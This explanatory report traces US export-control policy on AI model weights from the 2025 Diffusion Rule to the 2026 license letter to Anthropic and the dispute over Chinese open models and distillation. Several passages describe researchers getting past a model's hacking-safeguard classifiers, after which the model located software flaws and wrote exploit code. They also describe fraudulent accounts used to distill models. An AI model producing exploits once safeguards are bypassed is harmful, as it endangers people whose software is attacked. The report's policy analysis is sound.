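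The order not to enforce covered the whole rule, including 4E091. BIS's long-term plans for weights were less clear. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights control and might abandon it or bring it back in another form. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might use new AI export restrictions as leverage in trade negotiations.

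### Why 4E091 stayed on the books

To remove text from the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency has to publish an amending rule in the Federal Register; a press release isn't enough. Commerce described the rescission as "announced" in the web version of its press release and as "initiated" in a PDF dated one day earlier. "Initiated" was more accurate, since Commerce later explained that it had begun a process but had not taken final action.

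The license requirement was therefore still in the regulations when the compliance date passed on May 15, 2025. By then 4E091 no longer applied only to hypothetical models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI had trained Grok 3, a closed model released that February, with several times 10^26 operations.

The rule's text was still in the regulations more than a year later. As of June 8, 2026, *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, required a license to send 4E091 weights to any destination. In August, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still set out the exception for companies based in the United States and partner countries, including its storage conditions.

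In its regulatory agenda for spring 2025, BIS had planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. The word "portions" left open whether the weights entry would remain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on July 23 that work on the replacement was continuing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The senators in that article wanted to keep the security requirements for overseas data centers, which they called a backstop against moving the country's main advantage in AI abroad. BIS had taken its storage conditions for closed weights from the same set of requirements.

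On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS withdrew the draft 15 days later without publishing it.

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the interim rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the January 2025 rule.

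| Date | Event | Legal position of 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | Diffusion Rule takes effect | In the regulations, but compliance not yet due |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces the rescission | Text unchanged; BIS will not enforce it |
| May 15, 2025 | Compliance date | License formally required |
| March 13, 2026 | BIS withdraws its draft replacement | No change |
| May 12, 2026 | Congress's audit office issues its decision | Still legally in effect |
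| November 19, 2026 | New BIS rule takes effect | Removed |

The entry was in the regulations for 22 months. Companies formally needed a license for the last 18 of those months, although BIS wrote in November 2026 that it had never enforced the rule.

Export control law still treats closed weights differently from published ones after the removal of 4E091. Unpublished weights in the United States remain subject to the EAR, usually as EAR99 items, so controls on prohibited users and uses still apply. BIS can also impose a new license requirement on them without first changing the definition of "published".

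### Whether BIS could simply stop enforcing the rule

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and it lets Congress overturn the rule through a special procedure.

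GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treated the announcement as two actions. Commerce had only planned the rescission, so there was nothing final for Congress to review. But it had already decided not to enforce the rule against any exporter, and it had no process under way for reconsidering that decision. GAO concluded that this non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

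Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier cases in which GAO had treated changes in enforcement as internal procedure, including a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO distinguished those cases because they had left people's legal duties unchanged, while Commerce had set aside a body of licensing duties and was acting as if it had already repealed them. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the policy hard to describe as internal.

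By GAO's reasoning, 4E091 was legally in effect but BIS was not enforcing it, and the policy of not enforcing it had never validly taken effect. GAO could not make BIS enforce the entry. Congress could have voted to overturn the policy, but it would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The decision mattered most to companies holding closed weights above the threshold. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 export control act. If an American company had sent a controlled model to a customer in Brazil without a license in June 2026, a later administration could in principle have pursued it until June 2031. BIS's public promise not to enforce the requirement would have given the company a strong defense.

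The customer might also have had a problem, because General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. A cloud provider storing the model for the Brazilian customer could have had the same problem. None of this affected companies that used or shared open-weight models.

### The guidance on training

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also issued three guidance documents about chips. One was a policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models for customers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a license for any item, even one not on the control list, if the exporter knows it may serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose. These controls also cover support by Americans, such as contract services.

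Morrison Foerster described two questions that a chip exporter or data center had to ask:

1. Will someone use the chips to train a model for a customer located or headquartered in one of these countries? If so, this is a red flag, and the company has to investigate.
2. Does the company know that the model will serve a prohibited military-intelligence or weapons purpose? If so, it needs a license.

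"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot avoid having knowledge by ignoring evidence. The guidance made it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance, and BIS warned that failing to investigate could lead to a heavier penalty. However, the guidance was not a regulation and did not ban Chinese companies from training models on American chips.

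These controls apply even if the developer plans to publish its weights, because they cover the chips and services used before the model is finished. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents American chips to a Chinese startup, and learns that the startup is training a model under contract for a weapons institute and will post the weights online when training ends. The data center still needs a license. Once the startup has published the model, however, the guidance gives BIS no way to stop the institute from downloading it.

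A harder case is a startup that trains a general-purpose open-weight model and has no connection to the military. Once the weights are public, some military laboratory will probably try them, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama. If that probability alone counted as knowledge, nearly every capable open-weight model trained for a Chinese company would need a license. BIS treated such training as a red flag, which suggests it expected suppliers to look for evidence about the particular customer. The government settled a similar question for encryption software in 2000, when it stated that posting code online did not by itself establish knowledge of a prohibited export.

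The policy statement covered part of what the Diffusion Rule would have done. According to the National Law Review, BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely, and the Diffusion Rule tried to close this gap with provisions tied to 4E091. The May guidance depended on a model's purpose rather than its size, which those provisions had used. It could therefore cover a small model for designing weapons, which 4E091 would have missed. But a Chinese company could train a commercial model with far more than 10^26 operations without a license under the guidance, as long as its supplier had no knowledge of a prohibited use.

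In its press release, BIS described the warning more broadly, as covering both "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Inference means running a finished model, so an American company that downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it on its own chips is doing inference with a Chinese model. But ordinary business use is not a military-intelligence or weapons purpose.

In another of the documents, BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls, because it presumed that someone had broken its rules in designing or making them. This could affect a developer that trained an open-weight model on these chips, but someone who only downloaded the model would not be using the chips.

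### From restriction to promotion

President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement for large models, on his first day in office. The May rescission coincided with his visit to the United Arab Emirates and the announcement of a five-gigawatt AI campus there. The partners reportedly planned to import hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips for the campus. The administration set out its wider approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House policy document released on July 23, 2025.

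One section of the plan encouraged open-source and open-weight AI. The White House wrote that startups could use such models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments could run them on sensitive data, and that academic researchers needed them. It also argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so had "geostrategic value". It wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

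The White House plan left the decision about whether to publish weights to each developer. It mostly proposed practical help, including better access to computing power for startups and academics, more support for a shared national research facility, and a Commerce Department effort to get small businesses to adopt open models. The plan did not propose changing how the EAR treat published weights.

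In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. The sum was small beside what the largest AI companies were spending. The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Meta was becoming more hesitant. A week before OpenAI's release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Federal policy encouraged open releases but could not require Meta or any other company to keep publishing its best models.

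#### The export program

On the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The program invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers, combining chips, data centers, models, data systems, security measures and applications. Commerce would choose which packages to support, and the companies could then receive diplomatic help and government financing. The department launched the program in October 2025 and asked the public how it should work.

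A package could contain either open or closed models. Open weights appeal to a buyer worried about depending on a foreign supplier, because the buyer can keep running them if relations with Washington deteriorate. An American company might prefer to include a closed model and charge for hosted access.

The order also required companies to comply with export controls. While 4E091 was in the regulations, BIS's written policy was to presume denial if a package included a copy of a controlled closed model for an Indian company, even though another part of the same department was trying to promote the sale. The conflict had little practical effect because of the non-enforcement policy, and companies could avoid it entirely by including an open-weight model instead.

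### Open models as a means of influence

The case for promoting American open models is that adoption makes switching to other models more expensive and lets American companies sell chips, cloud services and technical support to users. A company that builds on a model writes software around it, trains its staff to use it and creates specialized versions, while other developers publish compatible tools.

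Models can also spread political assumptions through their answers. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, tested several DeepSeek models, following the Action Plan's recommendation to study Chinese models for censorship and official propaganda. It found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American comparison models. The White House would prefer that people around the world who build on free models use American ones.

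However, open weights give the United States less leverage than chips or hosted services do, because neither the US government nor the developer can withdraw a downloaded copy. A foreign government could run an American open-weight model on Huawei hardware and retrain it to give the answers it prefers. It would still be using American technology, but American companies might earn nothing from it and would have no control over how the government used the model.

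The security objection is that no one can control who receives published weights. Under the export program, Commerce can support a sale to a friendly country and refuse to support one to a rival. But when a developer posts weights to win users in Jakarta or Nairobi, a weapons laboratory in Russia can download them the same day.

The conflict between influence and security is sharpest for the most capable models. A weak open model poses little danger, but few people will build on it if a better Chinese one is free. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight models trail the closed American frontier by four months, and American developers hold back their open releases for nine months to test them and fix software flaws the models could exploit. The American releases would arrive five months behind the Chinese ones. Shortening the wait to three months would put the American releases ahead but leave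 much less time for safety work.

To test the risk of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, since outsiders could do the same once they had the weights. Even then, it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It added slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open-weight models. The results support the model's release in August 2025, but a developer would have to repeat the test for each stronger model.

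The Action Plan called on CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks in voluntary partnership with their developers, but did not give the government power to block a release. In September 2025, Senator Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have made evaluation compulsory. It would have applied to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure BIS had used in 4E091.

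The bill would have required developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill defined deployment to include providing a system outside the developer's custody, which on its face would cover posting the system's weights. The EAR's exclusion for published technology would not have exempted developers, because this was a domestic testing requirement, not an export control. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

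## June 2026: a license requirement for two closed models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter saying that it needed a license to export two of its closed-weight models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce did not invoke 4E091, which was still in the regulations but which BIS was not enforcing. It withdrew the license requirement 18 days later.

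### From the letter to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, which was released to the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations for defensive software security work.

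Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. *License to model* (2026), a note by another law firm, HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top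 AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter.

Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers organizations incorporated abroad. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship and immigration status, but it had no reliable way to check even nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also arrive through other companies' internal tools and automated agents, so checking the people who log in directly would not have been enough. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

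On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of Commerce-approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first.

Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

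### The powers that Commerce cited

An is-informed letter takes effect without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a broader public rule. Those letters dealt with particular buyers, while the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their approval, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July (S&P Global (2026)).

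According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for "any item subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Iran or several other listed countries (BIS, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*).

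That section defines a "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, making, operating or maintaining weapons and other military items to support an intelligence organization of the armed services. Russian military intelligence could clearly use a model that finds software flaws, but Lutnick did not explain which use within this definition he had in mind. The section also gives no direct reason to require a license for users in Canada or Japan, unless Commerce feared that they would pass their access on. Because BIS reviews all applications under the section with a presumption of denial, a hospital in Toronto would on paper have faced the same near-ban as one in Moscow.

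The other power came from 50 U.S.C. 4817, the part of the 2018 export control act that deals with emerging technologies. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only for technology that the government has already identified under an earlier subsection (LegalFix). The identification process includes a notice and comment period, and the government has to consider whether other countries are developing the technology and how well controls would limit its spread (FindLaw).

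Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for an answer by June 26.

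### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The operative sentence of the June 12 letter required a license to export the models and did not mention access. Anthropic understood it to cover any use by a foreign national. Lutnick evidently read it the same way. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his second letter as permitting "certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable.

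*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best. But controlling them would have affected only people who could obtain the files, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have been needed to fix the problem. It would not have stopped a customer in Paris from using Fable.

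BIS's past statements are the main evidence that access is not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the 2014 opinion, BIS concluded that a company does not export software when customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. This is consistent with BIS's 2016 position that potential access is not a release.

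Congress had also been working on a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still not law in August, according to the consultancy Timewell (2026).

Commerce did not publish a legal argument, but others have suggested what it might say. One suggested argument is that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, and so obtain much of what the weights can do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that distillation should not count as a release, because the deemed export rule excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can sometimes laboriously work backward from it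 to the source code.

Commerce's better argument is that an output explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could count as technology. The customer receives that output, so it has clearly been released. Latham & Watkins also stress that the old advisory opinions depended on their facts. In the 2009 case, customers produced their own data on rented computers, whereas here Anthropic's model generates the answer.

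This argument would support a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. Most of Fable's output has nothing to do with hacking, and the letter named neither the controlled items nor any type of output. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have had to justify the blanket ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

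No court decided the question. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Fable was protected as informational material. Harvard Law Review treats that protection as part of sanctions law and absent from the EAR, but Congress also wrote it into the emerging-technology power that Commerce had cited. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

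### How the letter differed from the 2025 rule

| | Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound | Anyone holding covered weights | Anthropic |
| How Commerce chose the models | 10^26 or more training operations | By name, reportedly because of their hacking ability |
| What needed a license | Transfers of weights | Any export of the models, which Anthropic and Commerce took to include hosted access |
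| Form | Published regulation, with four months before compliance | Private letter, effective at once |

Mythos and Fable show the limits of counting training operations. They share one underlying model, so 4E091 would have treated them identically, even though one refused many requests that the other would answer. Judging models by what users can get them to do reflects the danger better. But Commerce published no test or threshold, so other developers could not tell whether their models would be covered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

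The letter was also much stricter toward allies than the 2025 rule. Under that rule, a British bank with secure storage could have received controlled weights without a license, but in June 2026 it could not even query Fable. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and the letter had no waiver for permanent staff like the one in the earlier rule.

The letter had its effect within hours, while a published rule would have taken Commerce at least weeks. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course for the future. Once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could list them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that every developer would know which features were controlled.

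### What such a letter could do about open weights

Unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR even without a list entry, so BIS could send a developer a letter under section 744.22(b) a week before the planned release of an open-weight model. The developer would then need a license to send the weights to a foreign business partner or an overseas hosting company, or to let a foreign engineer handle them.

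It is less clear that the developer would need a license to post the file publicly. Publishing needs no permission under the EAR, and only the encryption rules expressly treat putting software online as an export. A developer could argue that the weights are no longer subject to the EAR once they are public. BIS could reply that uploading them to a server abroad exports them before they are public. It could also extend its June position by arguing that if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, letting a foreigner download it must count too. A company risking criminal penalties would probably not want to be the first to test this in court.

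After publication, the letter would no longer legally restrict the weights, because they would no longer be subject to the EAR. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion might have helped Anthropic, since Fable was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because the millions of people who could use Fable could not obtain its weights.

Amazon's researchers reported their bypass after Fable's release. Because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled or rented, it could switch the model off that evening, train a better classifier and turn it back on. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model. If Fable had been open-weight, people would have been downloading it for three days by the time the letter arrived, and none of them would have had to install the new classifier.

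With the order, Commerce may have been withholding an ability that foreigners could already get by downloading an open-weight model. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. The four House members had asked Lutnick whether open-weight models in public use had the capability that concerned him. But the government may have had a broader concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and officials may have feared that a more effective bypass would open up the rest of its abilities.

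### Whether foreign users turned to open models

Critics said the order would drive foreign customers away from American closed models and toward open-weight ones, which Washington cannot switch off. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that removing the best American models from all foreign use showed that government decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind their AI export program. Some European lawmakers called the power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

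In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the fullest case that the shift was already under way. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight series. The Japanese company Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

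These facts show that competitors saw a sales opportunity, but not that customers switched. Z.ai and Rio cannot have built their models in response to a letter sent a day or two earlier, though they may have changed the release date or the advertising. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before June 12, since it began in 2024, and OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare what foreign customers used in May, late June and August, or check whether those who left came back, which would be better evidence.

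Customers also had closed alternatives, including Anthropic's older models. The outage lasted less than three weeks, and replacing a model throughout a large company's software can take longer. The outage could have a greater effect on later contracts, because buyers now knew they could lose access in an evening. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thought Europeans were reading too much into the order. He allowed that it might have been disproportionate but saw no deliberate attempt to cut off Europe or other allies. The absence of such intent may do little to reassure buyers worried about reliability.

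### The government's case

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

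The official who spoke to Axios on June 12 gave a more practical reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This relies on the familiar argument that even a short lead gives defenders time to fix their systems. That argument holds only if the banned model is ahead of what attackers already have.

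Anthropic denied that the bypass gave anyone such an advantage. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Anthropic also wrote that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI center found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and Commerce did not publish the assessment behind its order, so outsiders could not compare that assessment with Anthropic's account.

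Kessler told the House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He pointed developers to the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order in early June, which lets them show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Asked how the government could make the next company take part, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

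## Summer 2026: the dispute over Chinese open models

About five weeks after the June letter restricted foreigners' access to American closed models, a dispute arose in Washington over Americans' access to Chinese open models. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. It first offered the model as a hosted service, then published the weights around July 27. Within a week of the announcement, White House officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened to punish Chinese companies that did so.

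### Kimi K3 and the distillation charge

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model yet, according to The Information. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked it third among all models and another ranked it second. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. Fortune (2026) put its price at $15 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. American companies such as DoorDash and the coding startup Cursor were already using earlier Kimi models.

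Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote on July 22 that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to Chiacu, he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips of that generation, which US rules are meant to keep from Chinese companies.

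Kratsios had made a broader charge of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He defended legitimate uses of distillation, a common way to make smaller, cheaper models, but objected to using it covertly and on a large scale to copy a competitor. Anthropic had said that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

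China's embassy in Washington called the accusation against Moonshot "entirely unfounded" (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). The Chinese Commerce Ministry said there was no evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases (statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

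Moonshot had only about 18 days of ordinary access to Fable before it announced K3, because Commerce's order had kept Fable offline for much of June. That is too short to build a model of K3's size from Fable's answers, but it could be enough to improve a nearly finished one. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticized the June order and now worked at OpenAI, thought distillation could not explain K3's performance.

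If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the three labs together obtained 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text that DeepSeek used to train the model underlying R1. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but it could matter much more later, when developers use selected examples to teach a model to reason or write software.

The US government made a stronger claim on September 8. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The advisory also said which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names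 six Chinese AI firms*. Those details support the charge that the companies distilled American models, but do not show how much weaker their models would have been without distillation.

### The restrictions officials considered

Officials had tried to discourage the use of Chinese models before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

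- adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans generally need a license to supply;
- issuing a security advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office that would discourage American companies from using the labs' technology;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
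- using Commerce's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation crossed the line into theft. Uren thought it seemed certain that the administration would list some Chinese companies. But Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official had called discussions about listing Moonshot preliminary. BIS had gone further on hardware and was formally investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips.

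According to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration had not added them, partly to avoid raising tensions with China.

Some proposals were narrower than a full ban. On July 29, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to support barring all federal contractors from using Chinese AI models. Cotton (2026) warned that the models might contain backdoors and that audits could give only limited assurance. He also wanted the government to support American open models, so that companies would have an alternative.

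### What each legal power could do

These measures restrict different things, although the public debate often treated them all as ways to ban Chinese models. Export controls do not stop an American from downloading K3, because the file is coming into the country, and the EAR does not cover published weights anyway.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on an American who downloads K3 and runs it privately |
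|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying the listed company with items subject to the EAR | None |
| Treasury sanctions | Most dealings with the company | Uncertain for a free download |
| Order under Commerce's foreign technology program | Specified transactions or services | Depends on the order, and possibly on a court |
| Procurement ban | Use by agencies or federal contractors | None, unless the ban covers that user |
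| Security advisory | Nothing by itself | None, though it may deter companies |

Axios reported that putting a lab on the Entity List would effectively cut off US access without a license. Stout (2026), a researcher at the International Center for Law and Economics, explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a listing restricts exports to the company but does not stop Americans from downloading its public models.

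A listing could still affect customers of Moonshot's hosted service. A Texas company that pasted its unpublished source code into a request to K3 on Moonshot's servers would be sending software to a listed company and would probably need a license. If it ran a downloaded copy of K3 on its own computers, nothing would go to Moonshot and the listing would not matter. A listing might also make it harder for Moonshot to train the next Kimi model, though US rules already restricted Moonshot's access to advanced chips.

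The government would need powers other than export controls to bar Americans from using a Chinese model. One is the Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services program, created under a 2019 executive order. It lets the department prohibit or set conditions on transactions involving technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. In 2024, Commerce used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. People who already had the software could legally keep using it.

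A similar order could stop Moonshot from selling subscriptions to Americans, or stop American cloud companies from hosting K3. That would affect many users even if the download remained legal. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Few small companies have the hardware to run a model that large, so most would ordinarily rely on a hosting company.

A ban on the model file itself would be harder to defend in court. Both the Commerce program and most Treasury sanctions rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. It is uncertain how the exemption applies to model weights. Stout thinks measures aimed at services and transactions have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge.

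Chinese law could cut off American access more directly than US law could. Uren described reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. China could order its companies not to publish future weights, while the United States could only try to limit what Americans did with weights already public.

### The campaign against a ban

Nearly 200 startups urged Trump and Lutnick in late July not to cut off access to Chinese open models. They wrote through a new group called the Little Tech Association, and signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. According to The Next Web, they warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

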